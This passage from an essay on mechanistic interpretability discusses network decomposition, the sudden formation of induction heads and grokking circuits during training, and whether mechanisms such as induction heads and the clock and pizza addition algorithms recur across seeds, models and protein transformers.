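The result is weaker evidence of separate mechanisms than the total suggests. Any shortfall larger than the estimated noise counted as a failure, so some failures may be small. When transfer works in only one direction, the broader circuit may include the narrower one. Rai and colleagues regard the seven pairs that failed in both directions as the strongest evidence, but even those circuits shared many of their connections. Entity binding accounts for 101 of the pairs, so the total mostly describes one task. Sequence completion, which resembles the copying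 that induction heads perform, transferred every time.

*Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* found a similar range in vision networks, where the overlap between circuits extracted for different image categories ran from under 1% to over 99%. A task or category name is therefore only a provisional description of a phenomenon. If a circuit works for the first box but not the eighth, the researcher should either narrow the phenomenon to the positions where the circuit works or look for a larger mechanism that covers every position.

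### Is there one correct decomposition?

Sharkey and colleagues hope to "carve a neural network at its joints". Their reason for thinking that a network has natural parts is an assumption common in interpretability work, that networks generalise by using the same computation for many inputs. If this is true, it is a fact about the network which inputs share a computation, and a decomposition that groups them correctly should predict behaviour on untested inputs. On this view, it is a defect of the method when autoencoder entries appear or disappear depending on the size of the dictionary or the choice of text.

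Williams and colleagues think the metaphor relies on too many assumptions. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the true level, because a part at one level can have its own mechanism at the next. Feature splitting may be similar, with a small dictionary describing a network coarsely and a large one describing it in more detail. They conclude that researchers should judge decompositions by how well they support causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and that different purposes may call for different decompositions.

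Simon's account partly supports both sides. Near-decomposability comes in degrees and can occur at several levels at once, as with the cubicles and the rooms. A network can therefore have real divisions and more than one correct list of parts. For example, an entry for punctuation could be correct, and so could separate entries for commas and full stops.

Absorption doesn't fit this picture. An entry labelled "begins with S" that doesn't activate on "short" is a mistake, not a different perspective or a coarser or finer version of the right answer. Pluralism also needs care when decompositions cut across each other, as heads and weight pieces do. A single head is a sensible part for explaining what that head attends to, because it turns its own match scores into proportions separately from the other heads. The pair of pieces that spans several heads is a better part for explaining how the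 layer as a whole attends to recent tokens, since removing the pair disrupts the whole behaviour.

The evidence so far supports this limited pluralism more than it supports a unique decomposition. The stable number of weight pieces is the best evidence for divisions that don't depend on the analyst's settings, but it comes from small models and from a method whose pieces reproduce the model imperfectly. Bushnaq and colleagues note that calling their components the network's true mechanisms requires accepting that true mechanisms exist outside toy networks.

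### Mechanisms without separable parts

Some processes may not divide at all in the way these methods require. A memory network that John Hopfield described in 1982 is a useful test because we know exactly how it works. It stores patterns p₁ to p_K, each a list of +1s and −1s with one entry per unit. Apart from the links from units to themselves, which are zero, its weights are

W = p₁p₁ᵀ + p₂p₂ᵀ + … + p_Kp_Kᵀ

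Each unit repeatedly adds up its weighted inputs and switches to +1 or −1 according to the sign of the total. If the stored patterns are few and dissimilar, a network that starts with a damaged copy of one usually restores it.

Every connection contributes to every memory, so no memory can be localised to its own group of units or connections. Cutting a few connections degrades every memory slightly. The network still plainly has a mechanism for recall, in which units add their inputs and switch state, and the weights determine how the units are organised. The weights also divide into terms with separate functions, one for each memory. Subtracting the term p₁p₁ᵀ erases the first memory and largely spares the rest. Parameter decomposition is meant to find parts of this same form.

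A trained network might have no parts with functions of their own, because however its neurons, directions or weights are divided, the pieces might depend too heavily on one another. The minimal definition of a mechanism would still apply, because it doesn't require near-decomposability. If proposed parts turn out to be nearly separable, that is evidence that the analyst's division matches the network's own organisation.

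A mechanism that cannot be divided into parts with separate functions may not be emergent, because an emergent structure must have a simpler description that still predicts the model's behavior. Gao and colleagues suggest that more capable language models may perform complex tasks in ways that "fundamentally defy simple description". A coarse description might still predict what such a model does, as fluid dynamics predicts how water flows without assigning a function to each molecule. If no simpler description did, the model would still have a mechanism for the task, but the shortest accurate description of it would be about as long as the list of the model's weights.

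## Abrupt appearance during training

Researchers often cite a sudden change during training as evidence that a network has acquired a mechanism, but a mechanism does not have to appear suddenly or come from training.

If a structure is absent from an early checkpoint, later training must have produced it, whether it grew quickly or slowly. But researchers can date a sudden change more precisely, and check whether behaviour changed at the same time. Many measurements drift upwards during training, so two gradual increases will correlate even if they are unrelated. Sudden changes are less likely to coincide by chance. If two unrelated changes each take up 2% of training and occur at random times, they overlap only about 4% of the time.

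But many real changes happen early in training, when the loss falls fastest, rather than at random times. If both changes had to fall within the first tenth of training, they would overlap about 44% of the time. Evidence from timing therefore needs support from experiments that move or remove one of the two changes.

### The jump in in-context learning

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, with one run for each. The largest had 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They wanted to explain in-context learning, which they defined as the improvement in a model's predictions as it reads more of a text. They measured it as

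loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

averaged over many texts. In models with more than one layer, this difference rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4, mostly between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, and then hardly changed. For the large models, that window was perhaps 1–2% of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump there. One-layer models showed none of these changes.

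Predictions for individual tokens also changed as we would expect from induction heads. In the Harry Potter passage, the models became better at completing a repeated "Dursley" but worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then. A general improvement in the use of context would not obviously make any prediction worse.

The timing alone is weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the large models had one checkpoint at about 2.1 billion tokens and the next at about 4.3 billion, so two changes could look simultaneous even if they happened at different times. Models trained on the same dataset also saw the same examples in the same order, which could have made them change at the same point in training, although small models went through the same change on a different dataset. Olsson and colleagues also worried about a common cause. Models might learn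 at this point to combine the outputs of heads in different layers, which would make induction heads possible along with much else.

They tested the connection by changing the architecture. In their "smeared key" models, each head can blend neighbouring keys by itself, so an induction head no longer depends on a previous-token head:

new kⱼ = s·kⱼ + (1 − s)·kⱼ₋₁

Training sets s, which lies between 0 and 1. One-layer models with this change showed the jump, and two-layer models showed it earlier than usual. A one-layer model has no earlier layer, so a general ability to combine layers can't explain its jump. Easier access to the previous token might help in other ways, but when Olsson and colleagues removed the induction heads from small models without MLPs, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such ablations for their largest models.

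*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports a more complete test on a minimal transformer, in which training amounts to changing 19 quantities. Three of them grow large as the loss drops, and together they make up an induction head. When the experimenters let training change only those three, the head formed slightly faster than when all 19 could change, so its formation didn't depend on changes in the other 16.

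### Different heads for a different measure

The mechanism a network uses during a sudden improvement may differ from the one it uses at the end of training. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) describes a small transformer whose loss suddenly falls almost to zero as an induction circuit forms. Early in training, its first-layer heads help by acting directly on the output. By the end, cutting that direct connection lowers accuracy by only 0.01 percentage points.

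Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found a larger shift in 12 language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning mainly as accuracy on tasks demonstrated by ten examples in the prompt. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs encode the task. To find function-vector heads, they averaged each head's output over many prompts for a task, inserted the average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much more probable the right answer became.

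In seven of the models, no head was in the top 2% on both the induction and function-vector scores, but a head that ranked very high on one usually ranked well above average on the other. To separate the effects of the two kinds of head, Yin and Steinhardt removed the top induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads, and vice versa. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as much as removing random heads, but removing function-vector heads lowered it substantially. On Olsson and colleagues' measure, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models with more than 345 million parameters, although the gap narrowed as models grew.

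Olsson and colleagues observed a jump in the difference between two losses. The jump is evidence about how models use earlier text to predict later text, but it provides little evidence about how large models learn a task from examples. Many researchers had used the term "in-context learning" for both, so the evidence seemed to cover more than it did.

Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function-vector heads start out as induction heads and lose that behaviour as they acquire the new one, but they never saw the reverse. They speculate that the simpler mechanism helps the network learn the more complex one. *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, however, presents evidence that a simpler solution can delay a more complex one. The transformers it describes first predict from how often each token has occurred in the context, then switch rapidly to predicting from pairs of tokens.

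### Addition on a circle

In grokking, a network fits its training examples early, does badly on new ones for a long time, and then quickly becomes good at those too. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied it in transformers that add two numbers modulo 113 (the remainder after dividing the sum by 113). They trained their main network, a one-layer transformer, on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those pairs right, but its accuracy on the rest stayed low for about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data) before rising to nearly 100%.

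The network adds by rotation, much as we add hours on a clock. If P is the modulus and k is a whole number that sets the frequency, the network represents a number a by the sine and cosine of the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P. It then combines the two numbers using identities such as

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c))

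This is largest when c is the correct remainder.

Suppose that P is 7 and the network has to add 5 and 4, so the answer is 2. With k = 1, each step around the circle is about 51.4 degrees, which puts 5 at 257.1 degrees and 4 at 205.7 degrees. The identity gives

(−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) ≈ −0.22

which is the cosine of 102.9 degrees, the position of 2. The table gives the score for every possible answer at two frequencies.

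| Answer c | Score with k = 1 | Score with k = 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | 0.40 |
| 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −1.12 |
| 5 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.28 |

The right answer leads by only 0.38 with one frequency but by 1.60 with two, because the waves peak together at the right answer and partly cancel elsewhere. When P is 113, the runner-up at any single frequency scores more than 0.998, so one frequency would barely separate the answers. The main network used five frequencies. Removing any one of them from its output scores raised the loss considerably, and keeping only those five lowered the loss by 70%.

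### The circuit came before the jump

Because Nanda and colleagues knew the algorithm, they could look for it earlier in training. They defined two progress measures, meant to track a mechanism's growth before its effects become visible. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the five key frequencies remain in its output scores. The excluded loss is its loss on the training pairs when only those five are removed.

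| Epochs | Training loss | Test loss | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high | Falls |
| 1,400 to 9,400 | Stays low | Stays high | Begins to fall | Rises |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | Stays low | Drops suddenly | Keeps falling | Levels off |

In the first phase, the network memorises the training pairs without using the key frequencies. In the second, it starts to depend on them even for pairs it had memorised, so the excluded loss rises. The circuit therefore forms over thousands of epochs in which test loss hardly changes. Test loss drops when the network removes the memorised answers that had been masking the circuit. Nanda and colleagues attribute this removal to weight decay, which constantly shrinks the weights during training.

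The five frequencies used in these measures come from the finished network, so the measures could be criticized for relying on hindsight. Nanda and colleagues address this by computing the excluded loss separately for all 56 possible frequencies and taking the highest value, and they report broadly similar curves. The restricted loss bends at about the time the test loss begins to drop, so the circuit doesn't develop at an even pace, and neither measure predicts when the jump will come.

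Whether the addition circuit appeared abruptly therefore depends on whether we measure test loss or restricted loss, much as the answer depended on the scoring rule in the dispute over jumps with model size. Averaging can also hide a jump. When Nanda and colleagues trained a transformer on five-digit addition, each digit of the answer had its own sharp drop in loss, but one drop was invisible in the average because it overlapped with another.

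### Parts that are useful only together

Mechanisms in particular may be expected to appear suddenly because their parts can depend on each other. For example, a previous-token head and an induction head help with copying only if the network has both. Nanda and colleagues suggest that training improves each part slowly while the other is weak, and faster as the other gets stronger.

A simple model shows the effect. Suppose that two parts have strengths u and v, that the circuit's strength is s = uv, and that the loss is ½(1 − s)². If u and v start out equal, gradient descent with very small steps gives

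ds/dt = 2s(1 − s)

The circuit then grows 25 times as fast at half strength as at 1% strength. A single part with strength s would instead grow at a rate of 1 − s, which is fastest at the start. A plateau followed by a rapid rise could therefore indicate that several parts depend on one another, and this dependence distinguishes a mechanism from an aggregate.

A sudden drop in loss doesn't reliably show whether a network has learned a general rule or a short list of separate rules, however. Nanda and colleagues also trained a one-layer transformer without an MLP on sequences of numbers from 0 to 19, to pick out the one number that was 10 or more. Ten separate lookup rules are enough for this task, yet the loss still fell sharply. A single attention head multiplies several sets of weights together, so the argument about interdependent parts applies within a head as well as between heads.

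The model also leaves open how growth begins, since neither part improves if both start at zero. Nanda and colleagues favour a "lottery ticket" explanation, in which the random starting weights contain faint versions of many circuits and training strengthens the useful ones. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) gives an explanation of this kind for the frequencies that emerge in a two-layer network. If this kind of explanation is right, a jump shows only that the structure was too weak to matter before, not that it was absent.

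### Controllable before it shows

Image generators can also have an ability before ordinary tests detect it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (2024) studies how diffusion models learn to combine concepts in a simple synthetic setting. Suppose a model has seen large red, large blue and small red circles, and is asked for a small blue one. In the first phase the paper describes, the prompt doesn't produce the right picture, but systematic changes to the model's internal values do. The prompt doesn't work by itself until the second phase. The paper's broader hypothesis is that generative models acquire such hidden abilities suddenly and consistently, and that tests based on prompts miss them.

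The two dates mark different phenomena. By the first, the model can draw a small blue circle if someone sets its internal values appropriately. A mechanism for drawing one from a prompt must also connect the words to those values, and it is complete only by the second date. The first date is also less certain, because an intervention can contribute something the model doesn't normally supply, as the patch that activated a dormant pathway did. The addition network avoids this problem because restricting it to the key frequencies only removes information, and the restricted network generalised before the full network did.

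### Jumps at different times in different runs

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. One prompt tested whether a model would continue a repeated sequence correctly. All ten runs at each size from 160 million parameters up learned to do this, but at different points in training. Some smaller models never did. Larger models learned earlier on average, and Baherwani and colleagues argue that this is why the chance of success rose with size in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*.

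In a typical run, the probability of the right token jumped between successive checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. Over the same interval, some heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to attending to the previous token or to the token they should copy. Baherwani and colleagues replaced the attention patterns of up to 16 heads in the earlier checkpoint with those from the later one. This recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier checkpoint lacked little besides those patterns. The team chose the heads for their effect on the same prompt, which probably makes the recovery look somewhat better than it would on a new prompt.

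Other work found much less variation. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula that uses the amount of text in each training step to predict when induction heads will form. In six training set-ups with three seeds each, the time at which the heads formed hardly differed between seeds. The two results are compatible because this one concerns when a type of head forms, and the other concerns when a model's first choice on a particular prompt becomes correct. A small difference between two runs could affect when the model gets that prompt right without affecting when the heads form.

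Evidence from timing is stronger when the change happens at different steps in different runs. If every run changes at the same step, the training schedule or the order of the data might have caused both the new structure and the new behaviour. But a fixed schedule can't explain why the two appear together at step 5,000 in one run and at step 40,000 in another.

Timing is weaker evidence when many things change at once. Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, tracked how well Pythia models distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". Performance shifted markedly at steps 1,000 and 2,000, or 2.1 and 4.2 billion tokens, close to the window in which Olsson and colleagues' models acquired induction heads. As performance improved, some heads began to attend from "lamb" to the word before it. Rivière and Trott therefore also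 ablated these heads, which impaired performance, especially in the smallest model. When they moved the disambiguating word to other positions, the smallest model's heads often failed to attend to it. The heads evidently helped the models distinguish senses, but their function was narrower than their timing suggested.

### Slow mechanisms and sudden changes without one

Some mechanisms develop over a large part of training. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, no MLPs and known induction heads. They slightly perturbed each head's weights and measured which token predictions changed along with the model's overall loss. They then plotted the tokens, placing those that depended on the heads in similar ways close together. Over training, tokens that repeat an earlier sequence gradually separate from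 the rest in these plots. The induction circuit forms across two consecutive stages of training, the second of which ends at step 17,500 of 50,000. The same kind of circuit forms far faster in Olsson and colleagues' large models.

The plots also show a group of spaces and line breaks moving away from the main body of tokens. The researchers call this group a "spacing fin" and associate it with counting such tokens. No jump in behaviour had led anyone to look for it. Their results make it a candidate mechanism, but an intervention is needed to show that the model counts spaces.

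The same computation can also develop smoothly in one setting and abruptly in another. Baherwani and colleagues trained transformers to predict rows of cells where each cell depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. As they made the rows longer, learning changed from smooth to abrupt, although the network still had to attend to the same three neighbours. For modular addition, Nanda and colleagues found that grokking disappeared when they trained on 60% or more of the possible pairs. Test loss then fell with training loss, and the networks still learned to add by rotation. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking becomes weaker as the number of values to add rises from two to five.

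A sudden change may also involve no new mechanism. In Olsson and colleagues' small models, the loss curves all bend slightly at step 4,750 because the training schedule reduced weight decay at that point. A scheduled cut in the learning rate, which sets the size of each step in gradient descent, can also lower the loss suddenly by letting the weights settle. One of their models has an unexplained spike in its loss that nobody has linked to a new structure. To rule out the schedule as the cause of the main jump, they checked that the jump didn't coincide with a scheduled change. This check is less clear for the small models, because the learning rate was still rising for the first 1.5 billion tokens and their jump came between about 1 and 3 billion.

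Abruptness is therefore evidence for a mechanism, not part of the definition of one. Otherwise, the rotation circuit would count as a mechanism in a network that groks but not in one that learns the same circuit from more data without grokking. A sudden change is useful mainly for connecting a structure to a behaviour. That connection is most convincing when researchers can change when one appears and see the other's timing change with it, as Olsson and colleagues did with smeared keys.

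## Recurrence across seeds, models and kinds of data

Researchers have found induction heads in transformers of many sizes, from two layers to forty. Recurrence of this kind is the main evidence for the universality hypothesis, the claim that different models trained on similar tasks learn the same or similar features and circuits (Bali, Stanley and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*). If the hypothesis is true, researchers could catalogue features once, in what an early statement of it called a "periodic table of visual features", rather than having to study each new model from scratch.

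Recurrence may also seem to show that a structure is real. The argument comes from Wimsatt, who in a 1981 essay called something robust if several independent ways of detecting it agree. Each method may be wrong, but they are unlikely all to be wrong in the same way. If three independent methods would each report a non-existent structure one time in ten, all three would do so one time in a thousand. Wimsatt also warned that methods can share a hidden flaw. If there is a 5% chance that one flaw misleads all three, the chance of a unanimous false report is

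0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051

which is about fifty times higher. Adding a fourth method with the same flaw would hardly reduce it.

### How independent are two training runs?

Two runs that differ only in their seeds share an architecture, a dataset and a loss, and the analyst usually studies both with the same tool. A finding that appears in both is probably not a fluke of one starting point, but any of these shared factors could have produced it. For example, Méloux and colleagues' sentiment probes succeeded across 100 copies of BERT with random weights, but that didn't show that BERT had learned anything about sentiment.

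| What the researcher compares | What differs | What agreement makes less likely as the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Two seeds | The starting weights, sometimes the order of the examples | One lucky starting point |
| An image generator and a classifier | The training objective as well | One objective |
| A text model and a protein model | The data as well | The statistics of language |
| Two methods on one network | The method | One method's bias |

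Only the last comparison is robustness in Wimsatt's sense, applied to a single network.

Models trained on the same data with different random seeds can make different predictions. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of five Pythia seeds at each of five sizes. Between about steps 16 and 256, the seeds became much more alike, because all of them were learning how common each token is. They then diverged until about step 2,000 as they began to use context, even though every model's loss kept falling. After that they slowly converged again, starting at about the time induction heads form. Larger models converged faster, and the smallest ended roughly as far apart as they had begun. On rare tokens, the models ended further apart than at the start of training. Because seeds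 can disagree, agreement between them is informative, at least for structures that use context.

Researchers who claim that a mechanism recurs also have to say which of its properties recur. In *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, Trott (2025) distinguishes five ways two circuits can match: in function, position in the network, timing of development, relations to other components, and location in weight or activation space. He argues that only a shared function is strictly necessary for two circuits to count as the same.

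### The same neuron

Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their weights, leaves the network's output unchanged, so there is no reason to expect neuron 379 to do the same thing in two networks. To compare networks, researchers look for neurons that respond alike. Li, Yosinski and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Convergent Learning* (2015) by pairing single neurons, predicting one neuron from a few in the other network, and matching whole groups. According to *Agent Embeddings* (2018), which reused their approach, they found that early edge detectors recur reliably, while more semantic features sometimes differ.

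Few neurons in a language model have a close counterpart in the same model trained from a different seed. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared every pair of neurons across five seeds of GPT-2 on 100 million tokens. They found that 1–5% of neurons were universal, meaning that they consistently activate on the same inputs. Most of these neurons had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families. Some switch off attention heads, for example, and others make the model more or less certain about the next token.

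The percentage depends on the definition. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, followed five seeds through training and scored each neuron by

excess = (best correlation with a neuron in the other model) − (best correlation after randomly mixing that model's neurons)

The second term estimates how well the neuron would match if single neurons had no special status. After 300,000 training steps, 11.3% of neurons had an excess above 0.4, 5.7% above 0.5 and 2.4% above 0.6. A neuron also counted as universal if it had a match in one other model, a weaker condition than recurring in all five.

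Nandan and colleagues then ablated neurons by setting their outputs to zero. Ablating the universal neurons changed the model's predictions substantially, while ablating all the others changed them very little. Taken at face value, this means GPT-2's predictions barely depend on about 94% of its MLP neurons, which is surprising enough to need replication. The two ablations may also not be equally severe, because zero may be a more unusual value for some neurons than for others.

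*Rosetta neurons* are units that match across models trained for different purposes. *Rosetta Neurons* (2023) compares a generative adversarial network with several other vision models on 1,600 generated images. A unit in the generator and a unit in another model match if each is among the other's five nearest neighbours, judged by where in the images they activate. A Rosetta neuron must have such a match in every model. Mutual neighbours alone are weak evidence, because the closest pair of units in any two networks, even random ones, are always mutual neighbours. It is more impressive that the researchers could use the matches to find generator inputs that reproduced sketches and cartoons. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives examples of Rosetta neurons shared by three families of language models, with about 350 million to 14 billion parameters, and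 by diffusion models and CLIP-type image classifiers.

The low percentages for GPT-2 are compatible with universality. If networks represent features as directions that involve many neurons, two networks could learn the same features but spread them over their neurons differently.

### The same direction, after a rotation

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to find such directions, but the results vary with the autoencoder's random seed. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with about 131,000 entries on the same activations from one language model, Llama 3 8B, changing only the autoencoder's seed. The autoencoders shared only about 30% of their entries. Anyone who compares two language models through their autoencoders therefore first needs to know how well two autoencoders trained on the same model agree.

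Directions are also hard to compare across language models. A rotation of the residual stream can leave a network's behaviour unchanged, so two seeds may represent the same feature along unrelated directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) tested this on nine seeds of Pythia-70m and on a small transformer trained on nested brackets. McCann trained an autoencoder on one seed and applied it to the others. In the later layers of Pythia, its reconstructions were worse than always guessing the average activation. He then used one batch of activations to fit a single rotation between each pair of models. These rotations were as large as random ones, and with them applied, the same autoencoder explained 85–99% of the variance.

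That recovery is weaker evidence for shared features than it looks. In the small transformer, the autoencoder explained 94–98% of the variance even in random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, so good reconstruction requires little more than a similar mean and covariance. A harder test is whether an autoencoder entry fires on the same tokens in both models. In Pythia, the average correlation between firing patterns was almost zero before rotation and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it, depending on the layer. A rotation therefore explains part of the difference between seeds, but much of it remains.

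McCann also reports that about 99% of dictionary directions in Pythia's middle layers had a close match in another seed's dictionary before any rotation, with an average cosine above 0.9. This is hard to reconcile with a random rotation, since the best match among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions would usually have a cosine below 0.2. The dictionaries may match because the autoencoders started from the same random dictionary and moved little during training. If so, the match would be an artifact of the method, and training more language models would only reproduce it.

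### The same kind of head in another place

Trott tracked previous-token heads in nine seeds of Pythia at each of four sizes. He scored each head by the average share of attention it gives to the preceding token, and recorded each model's highest score at 16 checkpoints. In nearly all the models, this score rose sharply between training steps 512 and 2,000. A single curve fitted to all 36 models explained 95% of the variation. The heads' location was less regular. At the smallest size, they tended to form in layer 3 in some seeds and in layer 4 in others, and their location showed little consistency between sizes.

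The heads therefore appear at a consistent time in training, but their location in the network varies. The shared training schedule may explain the consistent timing. Trott also measured only where heads attend and acknowledges that this doesn't establish what they contribute to predictions.

Bali and colleagues compared all the attention heads in 26 variants of GPT-style transformers. They trained 50 seeds of each smaller variant and five of each 12-layer variant. For every head in one network, they found the head in the same layer of another network with the most similar attention patterns, measured by cosine similarity, and averaged these similarities over the other networks. In an eight-layer model, the average was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Allowing matches in other layers raised the scores only slightly, and the best match for most heads was still at a similar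 depth.

These scores need a baseline, because even unrelated heads can have similar attention patterns. In these models the first token can attend only to itself, so all heads agree at that position. If two heads each put all their attention on a single token at every position, but on different tokens at every position after the first, their similarity on a prompt of n tokens is still 1/n, or 0.2 for five tokens and 0.02 for fifty. Bali and colleagues found that stability falls as prompts get longer, and this effect may explain part of the fall. They also found that heads in the middle layers differ most from others in their own layer. Where heads in a layer are similar, a head can have a close match even if no particular head recurs, so the high scores in the early and late layers may overstate how many heads recur.

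Stability also depended on the optimiser. Switching to one with a different form of weight decay made heads in the deeper models much more consistent, with almost no change in how well the models predicted text. The residual stream was more consistent than the heads under a measure that ignores rotations, so different sets of heads can evidently write similar information into it.

### Copying in protein models

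A protein is a chain of amino acids, and many proteins contain the same stretch twice, sometimes with mutations. *Induction Meets Biology* (Pomerants, Nikankin and colleagues, 2026) studied two transformers, ESM-3 and ESM-C, that learn to fill in hidden amino acids. When the researchers hid one amino acid in one copy of a repeated stretch, both models filled it in correctly at least 99% of the time if the copies were identical and about 79% of the time if they differed slightly.

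Pomerants and colleagues looked for the components responsible by comparing the protein with a version in which the other copy had been altered, and estimating how much each component's activation mattered. They consistently selected 149 of ESM-3's 1,152 heads. Of these, 99 attend at a fixed distance along the chain, 43 favour particular amino acids, and seven are induction heads, which attend from the hidden position to the corresponding one in the other copy. The induction heads are the first to raise the score of the right answer, and later MLP layers adjust it.

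The researchers selected heads by their estimated effect before sorting them by attention pattern, so they did not include the induction heads just because they were looking for copying. The recurrence is more informative than a match between two GPT-2 seeds, because neither English text nor next-token prediction can explain it. Attention and repetitive data could still explain it, since text models also have both.

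The mechanism recurs only under a fairly loose description, however. An induction head in a text model matches the current token, but in a protein model that token is hidden and the other copy may come later in the chain, so the model has to align the two copies by their surroundings. Neurons that respond to groups of chemically similar amino acids help with this. Of the two protein models, ESM-3 and ESM-C, only ESM-3 also uses neurons related to a protein's local folding. Pomerants and colleagues suggest this is because ESM-3 was also trained on protein structures.

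### Equal accuracy, different algorithms

Modular addition is a harder case for universality, because researchers know in detail how small networks do it. Nanda and colleagues' network placed numbers on a circle and added them by rotation. In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues called this algorithm the clock and showed that small changes to the architecture or starting weights can lead a network to learn a different one, the pizza.

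Both algorithms start with a and b as points on a circle, at angles wa and wb. The clock multiplies their coordinates to obtain the angle w(a + b). The pizza takes the midpoint between the two points, which is

cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

The midpoint lies on a line through the centre at half the required angle, and later steps in effect double that angle. If the first factor is negative, the midpoint is on the opposite side of the centre, but doubling turns the extra 180 degrees into a full circle. The two algorithms give each possible answer c a score proportional to

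clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The table again uses addition modulo 7 and shows the score of the right answer, 2, for three pairs of numbers. As before, k sets the frequency.

| Pair | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, k = 1 | Pizza, k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 5 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.62 |
| 6 and 3 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 0.90 |

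Both algorithms always give the right answer the highest score, so accuracy doesn't distinguish them. But only the pizza algorithm's score depends on the gap between the two input numbers. A pizza network can compensate by using several frequencies, because a pair that scores weakly at one frequency may score strongly at another.

Whether the mechanism recurs depends on how finely we describe it. Both networks put the numbers on a circle and score each answer by its distance from the sum, but only one multiplies the coordinates. The description that fits both is too coarse for us to predict which sums the pizza network will answer with less confidence.

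Networks with the same algorithm can differ too. In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Bilal Chughtai, Lawrence Chan and Neel Nanda trained networks on several operations, including modular addition. They concluded that the networks consistently learned algorithms from one family, but that which members they learned, and in what order, varied arbitrarily between runs. For addition modulo 113, the members correspond to the 56 possible frequencies. If two networks each used five frequencies chosen at random, they would share none 61% of the time. Researchers would usually conclude that the mechanism had not recurred if they identified it by its frequencies, but that it had if they identified it by the rule that uses them.

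### Comparing algorithms without describing them

To apply any of these standards to a large model, a researcher would normally have to work out its algorithm first. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a way around this. Their idea is that two models share an algorithm if altered versions of each, with the algorithm left intact, are as close to the other model as to their own. For models A and B, the test has four steps:

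1. Make variants of A and B by changing components outside the circuit for the task.
2. Check whether A's activations are at least as similar to those of its own variant as to those of B, allowing any linear transformation. Score 1 if they are and 0 if not.
3. Do the same for B, and add the two scores.
4. Repeat n times, call the total s, and compute the congruity, 1 − |s/n − 1|.

If both models use the same algorithm, each comparison should be like a coin toss, so s/n and the congruity are both about 1. If each model is always closer to its own variants, s/n is 2 and the congruity is 0.

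Sun and Toneva first measured congruity between transformers that check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms by hand, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks for each. Congruity was high between networks with the same algorithm. It averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting, so it seems to reflect how similar the algorithms are.

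They then applied the test to the task of choosing the indirect object. Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit, while Pythia models share a different one. The congruity scores fit this finding, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. But models from one family also share training data and an architecture, which could make their activations similar even if they use different algorithms. Two Pythia seeds known to solve a task differently would be a better test.

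Intermediate scores are also hard to interpret. GPT-2 predicting ordinary text and GPT-2 naming parts of speech had a congruity of 0.48, slightly higher than the average for two different sorting algorithms. The method also still requires some interpretation, because someone has to find the circuit before altering what lies outside it. If the circuit omits a component that matters, some of the variants will no longer use the original algorithm.

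### One-off mechanisms and unavoidable structures

Suppose a network adds modulo 113 using five frequencies. Under the minimal definition, these frequencies are part of its mechanism if removing any of them impairs its addition, even if no other trained network uses the same combination.

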